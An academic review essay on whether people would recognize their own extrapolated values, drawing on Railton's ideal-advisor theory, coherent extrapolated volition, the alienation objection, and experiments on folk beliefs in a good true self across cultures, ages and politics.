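# Folk judgments of the true self, predictions of future value change, and whether people would recognize their extrapolated values

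## Extrapolated values and the worry that people would not recognize them

A person's extrapolated values are the values they would hold after an idealizing process such as learning more, reasoning better and reflecting longer. Some philosophers use them to define what is good for someone, and some writers on artificial intelligence have proposed that a very capable AI should act on them. Both uses assume that the extrapolated values still belong, in some important sense, to the original person. Critics doubt this, objecting that actual people might look at their own extrapolated values and find them alien, or not care about them.

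Two lines of research in psychology bear on that doubt. Psychologists who study the "true self" ask which traits and changes people count as showing who someone really is. Others ask people to predict how much their own values will change, and compare the predictions with the changes that people remember or go through. Neither group set out to settle a dispute about the nature of the good, and their questions only partly match the philosophers'.

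### A traveller and his better-informed self

In *Moral Realism*, the philosopher Peter Railton (1986) describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie does not know he is dehydrated. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse, while clear fluids, which he finds distasteful, would soon make him feel better and even ease his homesickness. If Lonnie knew all this, he would want himself to drink the clear fluids. This extrapolated wish seems a better guide than his craving to what is good for him.

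Railton builds a general theory on such cases. He imagines giving an actual person, A, complete knowledge of his own body, psychology, history and circumstances, along with unlimited powers of reasoning and imagination. The result is A+. Railton then considers what A+ would want A to want if A+ were about to find himself in A's situation. Whatever would satisfy those wants is good for A. This is a form of ideal-advisor theory, the view that what is good for a person is what a fully informed, rational version of that person would want for them. A+ may want different things for A than for himself. For example, he has no use for more information, but he may well want A to get some. Facts about Lonnie's body and situation, rather than the advice, make the water good for him, and they also explain why his idealized self would recommend it. Railton gives much the same definition in *Facts and Values*,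 another paper of 1986, which he reprinted in a 2003 collection.

The milk is an easy case because Lonnie's aim, to feel better, never changes. The information only corrects his choice of means. An idealizing process might also change a person's aims, and the person might then not recognize the resulting values.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, asked in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) what an AI far more capable than people should aim at, given that its builders' moral opinions may be badly wrong. He proposed that it work out what humanity would wish for if people knew more, could think faster, were more like the people they hope to be and had matured further together, and that it act on those wishes where they agree. Unlike ideal-advisor theory, this is a plan for action, and it covers everyone at once. Yudkowsky saw that people might not recognize their extrapolated values. He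 called the gap between a person's present decisions and the extrapolated ones "distance". If the distance is short, the person would agree once someone explained the result, but if it is long, they would find the result incomprehensible.

### The alienation objection

Railton himself supplied the objection's main premise. In *Facts and Values*, he required that anything intrinsically good for a person (good for its own sake) connect with what that person would find to some degree compelling or attractive, "at least if he were rational and aware". He wrote that denying this would produce "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". In *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, Fanciullo notes that this passage is widely cited and illustrates it with the example of Ann. Her job feels tedious and meaningless, her family manipulates her, and her religion only shames her. It is hard to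 take seriously a theory on which her job, family and religion are good for her anyway.

In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Connie Rosati (1995) used the requirement against theories like Railton's, arguing that a person may not care about the things her ideal advisor cares about. Norlin (1995), in a review of the paper, gives the example of someone who freely tells her friends about their faults. Her advisor needs empathy to grasp fully how this feels to the friends. If the actual person has no empathy, she may not care that the advisor wants her to go easier on them, much as the cravings of an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self give someone who hates chocolate no reason to order chocolate pie. Rosati also worries that so much new information would change the advisor's character, perhaps for the worse. David Sobel, whom Murphy (1999) quotes, has a related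 concern that the limitations idealization removes do much to shape how people value things.

In steps, the objection to ideal-advisor theory runs:

1. Something is intrinsically good for a person only if that actual person, in reasonably good conditions, could find it to some degree compelling or attractive.
2. According to ideal-advisor theory, whatever a person's fully informed and rational version would want for them, for its own sake, is intrinsically good for them.
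3. For some people, the idealized version would want things of this kind that the actual person could not find compelling or attractive at all, even after hearing the reasons.
4. So ideal-advisor theory counts some things as good for people for whom they are not good, and the theory is false.

A parallel argument applies to coherent extrapolated volition, but it concerns authority rather than goodness. If an AI acted on values that the people it served could only reject, it is hard to see what would give those values authority over them.

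Premise 1 differs slightly from what Railton wrote, because his proviso allows the attraction to be hypothetical. A defender could say that A+, who is as rational and aware as anyone could be, meets the requirement on A's behalf. On that reading the objection does not arise. Rosati instead ties the reaction to what she calls "ordinary optimal conditions", in which, as Norlin explains, a person is free of emotional distress, knows the information available to her, and is still roughly who she was. Much of the dispute depends on which reading one accepts. Loeb (1995) argues that Railton's version accommodates the thought that a person's good depends on knowledge better than the philosopher Richard Brandt's earlier theory does, but only through an idealization that undermines the link with motivation Railton wanted to keep. Ultimately, Loeb argues, no full-information theory accommodates that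 thought.

Views also differ on how strong the person's reaction must be. A popular reading, which Fanciullo draws from Dale Dorsey and calls the Resonance Constraint, requires the person to value the good thing itself. Fanciullo finds this too strict, because infants, cats and dogs can fare well or badly without being able to value anything, and someone who enjoyed a lifetime of eating, dancing and reading would surely have benefited, even without valuing the enjoyment. He requires only some positive feeling in connection with the thing. The choice between these requirements affects how often premise 3 would hold. A blunt woman who places no value on gentleness might still come to like the friendlier evenings it brought, and that could be enough to meet the weaker requirement.

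Rosati's second argument goes further and claims that the ideal advisor may be impossible. To compare a life of sympathetic attention to others with a life of resolute obtuseness, the advisor would have to appreciate both fully, but normal people can fully appreciate each life only if they are already a certain sort of person. An advisor who could appreciate both would have no independent personality from which to prefer one. Norlin replies that Rosati shows the idea is vexing but not that it is impossible. If Rosati is right, there may be no extrapolated values for anyone to recognize or reject when the choice is between very different lives.

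### Owning, endorsing and deferring

"Compelling or attractive" covers several different reactions. People own a value when they regard it as theirs, and disown it when they reject it as not theirs. They endorse a value when they think it is a good one to hold. They defer to a value when they let it guide their decisions, whether or not they now share it.

Suppose the blunt woman learns from a source she trusts that, with full knowledge and a working sense of empathy, she would put her friends' feelings ahead of frankness. She might endorse this value because she thinks gentleness is good and too rare. At the same time, she might disown it, insisting that it isn't her because she has always been the one who tells people the truth. She might also defer to it, holding back a blunt remark because a better-informed version of her would. She would still see frankness as her own value, though she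 might no longer endorse it.

Believing that a value is correct is different from owning or endorsing it. Railton uses David Hume's example of a "sensible knave" who cheats and steals whenever it suits him. The knave can admit that his attitude is unjust, understand what he is admitting, and ask why that should matter to him. He has made a sound judgment by a standard he accepts as real, but he neither owns nor endorses that standard.

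In *Alienation and meta-ethics*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines an extreme case of deference, in which humanity discovers that the highest good is to make as much helium as possible. People understand everything about this and still feel nothing for helium. Some dutifully start making it, but the value remains external to them, and Carlsmith doubts that anyone could act on such a value with full sincerity. In *On the limits of idealized values*, he treats deference to one's idealized self as ultimately optional, saying that hypothetical selves cannot tell a person what to value "unless you choose to let them".

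Whether people would follow a better-informed self's advice is a separate question from whether they see that self's values as their own, so evidence about one does not settle the other.

### Three judges

The reaction to a person's extrapolated values also depends on who is reacting and when. In *A Christmas Carol*, the spirits put Ebenezer Scrooge through a rough version of the idealizing process. They vividly show him his past, his present and his likely future, and his values change. On Christmas Eve he would have scoffed at the man he was about to become, but by Christmas morning he is delighted with the change. Readers are outside observers, and they tend to conclude, as Strohminger, Knobe and Newman remark in *The True Self*, that the later Scrooge has discovered his true nature.

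The alienation objection stated above concerns how a person reacts now to the values they would come to hold. After the change, the person may view those values more favorably, but would be judging them by those same values. An outside observer judges by their own values and can be repelled by something that suits the person very well. Railton concedes in a footnote that, to flourish, some people may need things that the rest of us find wrong or repulsive. Philosophers disagree about whose reaction has authority.

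In many true-self experiments, participants read about a stranger who changes in some way, then say whether the change came from the stranger's true self or from the surface self, the parts of a person that people think superficial or inessential. The experimenters are looking for a good-true-self effect, which is a tendency to assign to the true self whatever the participant regards as morally good. Strohminger and colleagues point out that the concept of a true self also applies to oneself, and some researchers do ask participants about their own true selves. Those answers come close to judgments about what participants regard as their own, but participants who judge a stranger are deciding what someone else should regard as their own.

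In prediction studies, people estimate how much their values will change, and researchers compare these estimates with the reports of people looking back or with later measurements of the same people. The researchers are looking for an end of history illusion, a tendency to expect less personal change in the future than one remembers or undergoes. Predicting the amount of change is different from reacting to the new values. Someone could foresee a large change and dread it, or foresee none and still feel at home with the new values when they came.

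### The psychological claim inside the objection

Premises 1 and 2 are matters for philosophical argument, but premise 3 is in part a claim about how people would respond, and writers on both sides have made predictions about it. Railton writes that someone who became vividly convinced that full reflection did not support a desire would "presumably" feel this as a count against acting on it, even if the desire remained. He grants that this response might be "merely psychological", but adds that naturalistic theories of value take such phenomena as basic. Carlsmith, in *Alienation and meta-ethics*, is "generally optimistic" that people can find harmony with the wisest versions of themselves. Rosati thinks some people may be indifferent. Norlin calls it an empirical question whether ordinary people would care what their advisors wanted for them, and does not pursue it.

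Strictly speaking, a definition of the good as what people would value after extrapolation fails if even one possible person would be alienated from their extrapolated values, and no survey could show that such a person is impossible. Psychological research is more useful for estimating how common this alienation would be and what kinds of change would provoke it. Anyone who proposed to act on the extrapolated values of all humanity would need to know both.

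No study has tested this directly by showing people their own fully extrapolated values, because nobody knows what those values are. Finding out would require the complete information that A+ has, which no experimenter has or could convey to a participant. Railton noticed that supplying the information may also disturb the psychology being measured, since even reflecting on one's preferences tends to affect them. And a participant who completed the process would be looking back as a changed person, while the objection is about the person who has not yet changed.

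Researchers can observe smaller changes. Railton suggests that a large change in belief may break down into a series of limited ones, so knowing how desires respond to each step could support an extrapolation to A+. This works only if the order of the steps does not matter, which he calls a "big if". Anyone who uses the psychology of ordinary change to assess the alienation objection must similarly assume that people's reactions to a stranger's reform, or to their own drift over ten years, are a fair guide to how they would react to a change far larger than anyone has gone through.

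## Experiments on which changes in others reveal the true self

Much of what psychologists know about reactions to a stranger's reform goes back to three experiments by Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014). They suspected that people believe everyone has something good deep inside, and use this belief to decide which of a person's changes show who that person really is. If so, two observers with different morals could agree on every fact about a man and still disagree about his true self.

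### Stories about strangers who change

In Study 1, 130 online participants each read about twelve strangers. Every story began with an instruction to imagine a man who "is different from you in almost every way", with a different job and different preferences. This was presumably meant to stop participants from answering as if the story were about themselves. The story then described something the man used to do or believe, and what he did or believed now.

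Eight of the stories described moral changes. They concerned alcoholism, terrorism, business practices, ethnic minorities, and the conduct of a boss, a father, a boyfriend and a police officer. Each story had two versions, so the father, for example, changed for the better in one and for the worse in the other. Each participant read four changes for the better and four for the worse, and the two halves of the sample read opposite versions of each story. The remaining four stories described neutral changes, such as a switch between Mac and PC computers or between football and baseball.

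Participants answered two questions about each story. In a forced choice, they picked which part of the man's personality had caused the change: his true self ("the deepest, most essential aspect of his being"), his surface self ("the things that he learned from society or others") or neither. They also rated how far the man, having changed, was being true to the deepest part of himself. On both questions, participants linked good changes to the true self more strongly than bad changes, a pattern called the good-true-self effect. The boyfriend story was an exception on the forced choice, where participants attributed good and bad changes to his true self about equally often.

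The experimenters decided in advance which changes were good, and few participants would have disagreed with them about terrorism. So Study 1 doesn't show whether people attribute to the true self what is commonly considered good or what they themselves consider good.

In Study 2, Newman and colleagues presented 201 people with eight politically slanted changes in a person. Four were changes that conservatives tend to favor: from homosexual to heterosexual, from unpatriotic to patriotic, from atheist to religious, and from promiscuous to monogamous. The other four went in a liberal direction: from denying global warming to supporting the environment, from sexist to egalitarian, from greedy to generous, and from vandalizing abortion clinics to leaving them alone. Participants rated how much they agreed that "there was always something deep within" the person calling him to the new way of life,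 and that his true self had then emerged.

Participants' judgments about which changes revealed a person's true self varied with their politics, although in the original study the difference was small. When an atheist became religious, conservatives were more likely than liberals to agree that his true self had emerged. The pattern reversed for a man who stopped denying global warming. Participants gave only ratings, so we can only guess at their reasons. Conservatives may have thought that the atheist had always been drawn to God, while liberals may have suspected that his family or new neighbors had talked him into religion. Conservatives may also have suspected that the man who changed his mind about global warming was following fashion.

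### Beliefs against feelings

People may identify the true self by some non-moral criterion that happens to favor good traits in most stories. Two such criteria have a long history: philosophers have often identified the true self with what a person approves of on reflection, while some novelists and poets have looked for it in the urges that come out when reflection stops. The standard philosophical example, a heroin addict who wishes she did not want the drug, cannot separate the first criterion from a moral one, because the desire she rejects is also bad. According to the Experimental Philosophy Blog, people place the desire for heroin outside her true self because it is bad, and would do so whether she rejected that desire or the desire to resist it.

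A better test needs someone who rejects a desire that at least some observers think is fine. Knobe described such a person, Mark Pierpont, in a 2011 newspaper essay discussed in a post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics. Pierpont was an evangelical preacher who urged gay people to seek a "cure". He was gay himself and fought his own urges, which he considered sinful.

In Study 3 of *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014), some participants read about a man who felt a strong distaste for people who engaged in homosexual behavior but concluded on reflection that homosexuality was perfectly acceptable. Others read about a man who strongly desired other men but concluded on reflection that homosexuality was wrong. Participants then said whether the man's belief was part of his true self. Liberals tended to include the accepting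 belief and exclude the condemning one, while conservatives showed the opposite pattern. If participants had equated the true self with reflection, they would have included the belief in both stories, and if they had equated it with urges, they would have included it in neither.

The two stories are not exactly symmetrical, because people may see sexual desire as a deeper part of a person than distaste. But this difference cannot explain why liberals and conservatives disagreed about the same story.

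This result matters for extrapolated values because reflection is a large part of any idealizing process. Participants did not treat a conclusion as belonging to the man's true self just because he had reached it by reflecting. Their judgments also depended on whether they thought the conclusion was good. The evidence is limited, though. The experiment covered one topic, and its brief description of a man thinking a matter over falls far short of describing someone with full information.

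The post on Practical Ethics objects that if people do think this way, their notion of the true self is inadequate, because a plausible account should allow that someone might be, at bottom, a racist or an opportunist. Its author would say that Pierpont's desires and his religious convictions both define who he is. This objection criticizes the ordinary concept and does not dispute Knobe's data, but it affects how to use them. If a judgment about someone's true self partly reflects the observer's own values, it is weaker evidence about that person's values, though it may still be good evidence about how people will react.

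### A replication with 803 participants

Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated Studies 1 and 2 with 803 Americans from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They left out Study 3, partly because it touched on religion, which they considered a sensitive and fast-changing topic in the United States. Their paper is a Registered Report, meaning reviewers accepted the plan before Lee and Feldman collected data, so they could not adjust the hypotheses to fit the results. They kept the stories close to the originals but removed names and genders, so the father became a parent and the boyfriend a romantic partner.

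They reported the size of each effect as a partial eta squared, which runs from 0 to 1. It is the variation in people's answers associated with the factor under test, divided by the sum of that variation and the variation the analysis leaves unexplained. The ranges in brackets are 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Test | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, forced choice | 0.39 (0.25 to 0.51) | 0.20 (0.16 to 0.23) |
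| Study 1, rating scale | 0.33 (0.19 to 0.45) | 0.22 (0.15 to 0.25) |
| Study 2, participant's politics by direction of change | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.11) | 0.35 (0.29 to 0.41) |

The Study 1 effects replicated but were smaller, as Lee and Feldman had expected because they thought the original figures were probably too high. The new effect sizes cover all three kinds of change, so part of the 0.20 comes from the neutral stories. Participants credited the true self with 68 percent of the good changes, 54 percent of the bad ones and 37 percent of the neutral ones.

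The gap between good and bad changes also varied a good deal between stories. On the forced choice, 65 percent chose the true self when the alcoholism story ended well and 35 percent when it ended badly. The romantic partner story again showed no clear difference. The effect reversed for the boss, with 59 percent seeing the true self in his change for the worse and only 44 percent in his change for the better. Perhaps people thought the improved boss had learned his manners from others, which was how the question defined the surface self. On the rating scale, however, people judged even the boss slightly truer to himself after he improved.

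The political effect, by contrast, was almost nine times as large as in the original study. On the nine-point scale of agreement that the true self had emerged, liberals averaged 6.11 for the liberal changes and 4.89 for the conservative ones. Conservatives averaged 6.63 for the conservative changes and 5.57 for the liberal ones. The original study made everyone choose a side, but Lee and Feldman let participants call themselves independent or "other", which they expected to reduce noise. This seems unlikely to explain the whole increase. American politics may also have changed between the two studies. The later estimate deserves more weight because the original was so imprecise that its interval started at zero.

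Most of the disagreement was about the conservative changes, where the two groups were 1.74 points apart, compared with 0.54 on the liberal changes. The smaller gap is not very surprising, because the "liberal" changes include becoming generous and no longer vandalizing clinics, and many conservatives approve of both. The two sets of items are therefore not exact opposites, and the size of the effect probably reflects the choice of items as much as the strength of the tendency. The direction of the effect is hard to doubt, however, because average ratings of the conservative changes fell steadily from 7.03 among the extremely conservative to 4.34 among the extremely liberal.

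### Are bad traits disowned?

Lee and Feldman added measures to Study 1 that make it hard to summarize these findings as showing that people disown whatever is bad. They asked separately how much each change reflected the person's true self and how much it reflected the surface self, on scales from 0 to 100, so participants could rate a change high on both. The averages for all the Study 1 questions were as follows:

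| Question | Good change | Bad change | Neutral change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True self chosen as the cause (out of 4 stories) | 2.72 | 2.14 | 1.46 |
| Person is now being true to the deepest self (1 to 9) | 6.81 | 5.23 | 5.74 |
| Change reflects the true self (0 to 100) | 68.4 | 54.9 | 45.7 |
| Change reflects the surface self (0 to 100) | 47.4 | 47.6 | 54.3 |

Participants rated good and bad changes the same on the surface-self scale, which is evidence against the idea that people attribute bad changes to the surface self. They also rated bad changes as reflecting the true self more than the surface self, and on the forced choice they picked the true self for bad changes more often, by 54 percent to 44. The results support the weaker claim that people attribute good changes to the true self more strongly than bad ones.

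People found the neutral changes most superficial. When the stranger took up a Mac, 71 participants in Lee and Feldman's manuscript saw the change as reflecting his true self and 305 his surface self. So the moral weight of a change seems to matter as well as its direction. Turning to crime or away from it seems to reveal more about a person than buying a computer does. However, 60 percent chose the true self for another neutral change, toward the country, compared with 33 percent for the change toward the city.

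The nine-point rating does not fit this pattern, because bad changes get the lowest ratings. The wording may be responsible. The other questions are about where the change came from, while this one is about whether the person is now being true to himself. Someone who starts drinking may be acting on something deep in himself and still be letting himself down, whereas someone who changes computers is not.

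The slogan also blurs who is judging, since the participants were outside observers and only the strangers themselves could disown these changes. Lee and Feldman did ask participants some direct questions about themselves. On scales from 0 to 100, people rated their own true self 82.8 for being morally good and 15.0 for being morally bad, compared with 71.8 and 27.2 for the average person's true self. Most people evidently think that human beings are mainly good deep down, with some bad mixed in, and that they themselves have less of the bad than others. Those who thought better of the average true self were somewhat more inclined to say that a stranger who had changed for the better was being true to himself (the correlation was 0.28, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one).

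Lee and Feldman also added a question about how far each change fitted social norms. In Study 1, participants mostly saw the morally better changes as the more normal ones, with correlations generally between 0.40 and 0.70. The link between norms and the true self was much weaker. On the nine-point scales it was 0.15 for good changes in Study 1, and 0.21 and 0.16 for the liberal and conservative changes in Study 2. On the forced choice there was no link. Even a weak positive link is odd, because the experimenters had defined the surface self as what a person learned from society, so fitting in should count toward the surface self. Lee and Feldman conclude that this definition may not match what people mean by the term, and they suggest that later researchers describe the surface self as the shallow, peripheral part of a person. The correlations cannot show whether norms influence true-self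 judgments or the other way round.

### Valuing, weakness of will and blame

Jim lives among extreme racists and thinks they are more or less right. He sometimes feels a pull toward racial equality and acts on it, but he wishes he could stop. On a common philosophical view, Jim does not value racial equality, because valuing something requires approving of it on reflection, and Jim disapproves of racial equality.

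Newman and colleagues took this story from earlier research for the first of five experiments in their paper on moral asymmetries, by which they mean cases where people judge someone's psychology differently depending on whether they approve of what he does. Of 54 undergraduates, some read the story above and the rest read its reverse, in which Jim believes in equality but feels a pull toward discrimination. They rated claims about Jim from 1 (strong agreement) to 9 (strong disagreement). Ratings averaged 4.41 for the claim that he valued equality and 6.63 for the claim that he valued discrimination. They averaged 4.07 for the claim that his true self was drawing him toward equality and 5.63 for the claim that it was drawing him toward discrimination. Yet the two groups hardly differed in what they thought Jim believed or felt.

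The researchers tested whether views about the true self accounted for the asymmetry by running a mediation analysis, which measures how much a difference in one set of answers shrinks after controlling for another set. The standardized effect of the story on valuing fell from 0.50 to 0.34 when they controlled for ratings of Jim's true self, beliefs and feelings. Only the true-self ratings contributed reliably to the drop.

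Of the five experiments, this one is the most informative about extrapolated values. Jim disowns the pull toward equality, yet observers lean toward counting it among his values. Observers can therefore judge that a value is really someone's own even when that person disagrees, and the observers' moral views help explain why.

The same idea explains judgments about weakness of will less well. John, a professional assassin, decides to give up killing because it is wrong, but the next day the money tempts him and he kills again. In the reverse story, he decides to go on killing, but a feeling that it is wrong gets the better of him and he looks for other work. He goes against his decision both times. Yet 139 participants, who read these stories or similar ones about a robber, saw much more weakness of will when he went back to crime (5.73 on a nine-point scale) than when he gave it up (2.74).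 Newman and colleagues propose that people call an act weak-willed when it goes against the true self. Participants agreed slightly more that the relapse went against his true self (3.42) than that giving up crime did (2.67), but both averages were well below the middle of the scale. On average, then, they did not accept that killing or stealing went against this man's true self. Most of the asymmetry also remained after the researchers controlled for views about both his true self and his decision, with the standardized effect falling only from 0.66 to 0.60.

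Judgments of blame and praise show a similar pattern. People blame someone less for smashing a car window in uncontrollable anger than for doing it calmly. But they praise someone who gives away his jacket in uncontrollable sympathy about as much as if he had thought it over. The proposed explanation is that people see the sympathy as part of the true self and the anger as outside it. Among 327 participants, this asymmetry was only marginally significant (p = 0.08), which means that a difference this large would turn up about one time in twelve even if there were no real asymmetry. Participants also rated how much each act reflected the person's true self. Impulsive bad acts averaged 6.11 out of 9, but deliberate bad acts averaged 7.11, almost the same as the good acts (7.14 and 7.18). People seem willing to see a bad act as reflecting the true self when the person meant to do it.

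Newman and colleagues also found that participants called contented people less happy if they lived badly. In their last experiment, they tried to change beliefs about the true self. They told 570 people that a man was either good or evil at the core, then gave them one of the earlier stories about him. They predicted that people who were told he was evil would be more likely to say, for example, that he valued discrimination or was happy living badly. Across all the stories combined, answers shifted in the predicted direction, by 0.53 standard deviations for happiness, 0.35 for blame, 0.16 for weakness of will and only 0.10 for valuing. The researchers suggest that participants may still have suspected some good in the evil man, as audiences do with Darth Vader. This is possible, but it makes the theory harder to test. A simpler reading is that beliefs about the true self are one of several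 influences on these judgments, and the evidence that they cause judgments about valuing is still weak.

### What a short story leaves out

Stories like these isolate one factor well. When the same story runs in both directions, a difference in the answers must come from the direction of the change or from something the direction suggests to the reader. Judging strangers also gives participants little reason to flatter themselves. This matters because, as Chambers (2025) notes in *Successfully replicating positive evaluations of our "true selves"*, his recommendation of the replication, people also overestimate their abilities and achievements, so a favorable view of one's own true self might have nothing to do with true selves in particular.

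But the stories do not say why the person changed. Some participants told Lee and Feldman that they had too little information to judge without knowing the motive, and some found the changes confusingly abrupt. Readers had to imagine a cause, and they may imagine different causes for good and bad changes. For example, they may assume that a man who stopped drinking came to his senses, but that a man who started drinking went through a divorce. If so, part of the good-true-self effect comes from assumptions about how people usually go wrong. Those assumptions would not carry over to extrapolated values, where we know in advance that the person changed because they learned more and thought harder.

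The changes in Study 1 were also easy to evaluate. On a scale from −100 (very bad) to 100 (very good), participants' ratings averaged between 67 and 84 for the good versions and between −51 and −84 for the bad versions. People may not find an extrapolated value so clearly good or bad. In Carlsmith's helium example, people feel indifferent to helium rather than finding it bad. The political stories are less one-sided, but most participants would already have had opinions on religion or global warming. No participant read about a stranger who had learned something the participant did not know and had come to hold a value the participant found strange.

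Participants also did not judge whether the stranger was still the same person, which other experiments test, or whether he should follow his new values. The replication, which provides the most reliable numbers, included only native English speakers born and raised in the United States, so it cannot show whether the effect holds for people in general or reflects how Americans talk about the self.

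## Whether the belief in a good true self holds across cultures, ages and persons

Americans tend to think well of themselves and to treat the self as private and separate from other people. If the good-true-self effect comes from either habit, it may not hold elsewhere. De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues (2018), in *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self*, looked for the effect where it might plausibly be absent, among people who think badly of humanity and in three countries where people tend to define themselves through their relationships.

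### People who think badly of humanity

De Freitas and colleagues measured misanthropy with a five-item scale from the 1950s, on which people rate their agreement, from 1 to 7, with statements such as "You cannot be too careful in your dealing with people". They recruited 280 Americans online and kept 262 after an attention check. Each participant read six of the earlier stories about strangers who change, either all for the better or all for the worse. Some then rated how far the stranger was now being true to the deepest part of himself, while others predicted whether he would go back to his old ways.

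The more misanthropic participants were, the more they expected a reformed man to relapse, but misanthropy made no detectable difference to their true-self ratings. Even participants who averaged above 5 on the misanthropy scale gave higher true-self ratings to strangers who improved (5.92 out of 9) than to those who got worse (4.10). De Freitas and colleagues conclude that misanthropy "only goes skin deep" because misanthropes expect people to go astray but still think there is something good in them.

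That conclusion may be premature. The scale mostly measures distrust, and someone could agree that one can't be too careful without having any view about what people are like deep down. Also, only about forty strong misanthropes answered the true-self question, so a modest weakening of the effect could have gone unnoticed.

A second experiment, with another 280 Americans, used the stories about an assassin and a robber who go against their decisions. Strong misanthropes rated the character's weakness of will almost four points higher on a seven-point scale when he gave in to temptation than when he gave in to his conscience. De Freitas and colleagues treat this as an indirect sign of belief in a good true self, but it is a weak one, because views about the true self explained little of the same asymmetry in the earlier experiments by Newman and colleagues.

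### Four countries

To compare countries, De Freitas and colleagues gave the original twelve stories to people in the United States, Colombia, Singapore and Russia, changing the strangers' names to local ones. Participants first completed twenty sentences beginning "I am". Coders who did not know the hypothesis sorted the answers into independent and interdependent self-descriptions. A positive score in the table means interdependent descriptions were more common.

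| Country | Recruited | Kept after attention check | Interdependence score | Good changes credited to the true self (out of 4) | Person is now true to the deepest self, good changes (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 133 | 119 | −0.06 | 2.51 | 6.65 |
| Colombia | 266 | 204 | 0.16 | 1.68 | 6.07 |
| Singapore | 170 | 102 | 0.15 | 1.77 | 6.14 |
| Russia | 143 | 126 | 0.41 | 2.15 | 5.99 |

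In all four countries, participants credited the true self with good changes more than with bad or neutral ones. The gap between good and bad changes did not differ significantly between countries on either question, even though the Russians described themselves in much more interdependent terms than the Americans did.

However, the countries differed in how often people credited good changes to the true self. Americans did so for well over half of them. Colombians and Singaporeans did so for fewer than half, more often attributing a stranger's improvement to his surface self or to neither. The four samples therefore share a contrast between good and bad changes, but the general belief that improvement comes from deep within seems to be more American.

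The samples also have problems. Forty percent of the Singaporeans failed the attention check. Participants outside the United States came from universities and averaged between 21 and 25 years old, while the Americans worked on an online marketplace and averaged 36. Students at large universities may also think more like Americans than other people in their countries do. Strohminger and colleagues predict that cultures with different morals would count different traits as part of the true self, but the stories could not test this because they described changes that nearly everyone judges alike.

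Strohminger and colleagues also cite research showing that Tibetan Buddhists, whose doctrine denies that there is a self, and Hindus in India both treat moral traits as more central to a person's essence than any other psychological trait. They also cite evidence that both Americans and Japanese expect bad traits to correct themselves over time. These findings suggest that a similar belief exists elsewhere, though none came from asking people which changes reveal the true self. A much larger recent comparison, *Who Cares More About Having Moral Traits?* (2026), covers 67 countries, but it concerns how much people care about being moral and about others seeing them that way. People could care a great deal about both without having any opinion about other people's true selves.

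Several scholars doubted that belief in a good true self is universal in the International Cognition & Culture Institute's *"True self" Journal Club General Discussion* (2017). Noga Arikha argued that the idea of a lone, authentic individual is largely a product of Romanticism. Dan Sperber suspected that the experiments themselves might produce the generous answers, since participants do not have to choose whom to trust and lose nothing by being too kind. He pointed out that in ordinary life people watch for hypocrites like Molière's Tartuffe, who hide bad character behind apparent goodness. Strohminger thought that cultural and anecdotal examples are good sources of ideas but need quantitative evidence.

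In the same discussion, Radu Umbres asked how people would judge a stranger who faithfully kept a duty that seemed senseless to them as outsiders, such as never eating pumpkins on Fridays. Extrapolated values might look just as arbitrary, but the original stories, which the four-country study reused, include no duty of this kind.

### Children

Heiphetz, Strohminger and colleagues (2018), in *Who am I?*, compared children aged 8 to 10 with adults. In their first experiment, they asked 62 children at a museum and 173 adults online how much a person would change if one of that person's beliefs changed. The children answered by pointing to one of five stick figures of increasing size. Both age groups thought a person would change more by reversing a moral belief that nearly everyone shares, such as a belief about whether hitting is wrong, than by reversing a disputed one, such as a belief about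 whether it is wrong to lie to be kind.

In the second experiment, adults thought someone changed more when a good belief turned bad than when a bad belief turned good, but children showed no such difference. The adults also expected the two kinds of change to affect a person's friendships to different degrees, and this expectation statistically accounted for the difference in their judgments.

Heiphetz and colleagues asked how much a person changes, which bears only indirectly on which changes reveal the true self. If people think that goodness was there all along, becoming good should look like a smaller change than becoming bad. Adults' answers fit this prediction but children's do not, so the asymmetry may develop during adolescence. Alternatively, a scale of five stick figures may be too coarse to detect it in children. Strohminger and colleagues cite earlier work in which children,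 like adults, expected people's traits to improve with time, and they take this as a sign of belief in a good true self. This evidence is ambiguous, because children may expect improvement simply because adults often tell them they will grow out of things.

### One's own true self and other people's

In most research on the self, people judge themselves more kindly than they judge others. Strohminger and colleagues claimed that the true self is an exception, because people see both their own true selves and other people's as good. But people could see both as good and still think their own are better. Zhang and Alicke (2020) compared the two directly in *My True Self is Better Than Yours*. Across five studies, participants rated their own true selves above other people's, first on traits and then on morally relevant behavior. Lee and Feldman later collected ratings that suggest the same.

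People may also look for their own true self and other people's in different situations. In *Your Truest Self*, a small qualitative study presented as a conference poster, Dulaney, Snyder and Graupmann (2020) asked when a person's true self shows. Participants more often said that their own true self emerged in situations without threat, and that other people's became visible under stress.

Some people do not fit the pattern. People who score above average on psychopathy do not treat morality as the most important part of someone's identity, while those with very low scores give it special weight. Strohminger and colleagues suggest that misanthropes still value goodness but no longer expect it, whereas psychopaths never valued it much.

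### Three explanations

Psychological essentialism is the tendency to think that things have a hidden nature that makes them what they are. People think this way about tigers and water, and Christy, Schlegel and Cimpian propose in *The Essence of the Individual* (2017) that belief in a true self is the same tendency applied to persons. In eight studies with 2,974 participants, they found that people describe the true self much as they describe other essences, for instance as unchanging and partly biological. People who believed more firmly in true selves also tended to hold other essentialist beliefs. The published version, *Why Do People Believe In A "True Self"?* (2019), reports that manipulating essentialist beliefs about things other than the self also shifted belief in true selves.

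This explains why people believe in a true self, but not why they think it is good. De Freitas and colleagues admit that nobody knows. Their main clue is that people idealize other things in the same way. When participants read about a nation with good laws in some regions and bad laws in others, they tended to treat the good laws as the nation's true essence. Similar results hold for rock bands, universities and scientific papers. Perhaps people assume that everything has a purpose and that fulfilling it involves being good. However, people often attribute a bad essence to a group they dislike, while still attributing a good one to its individual members. The children's results are another difficulty, because essentialist thinking appears early in life, yet the 8- to 10-year-olds showed no moral tilt.

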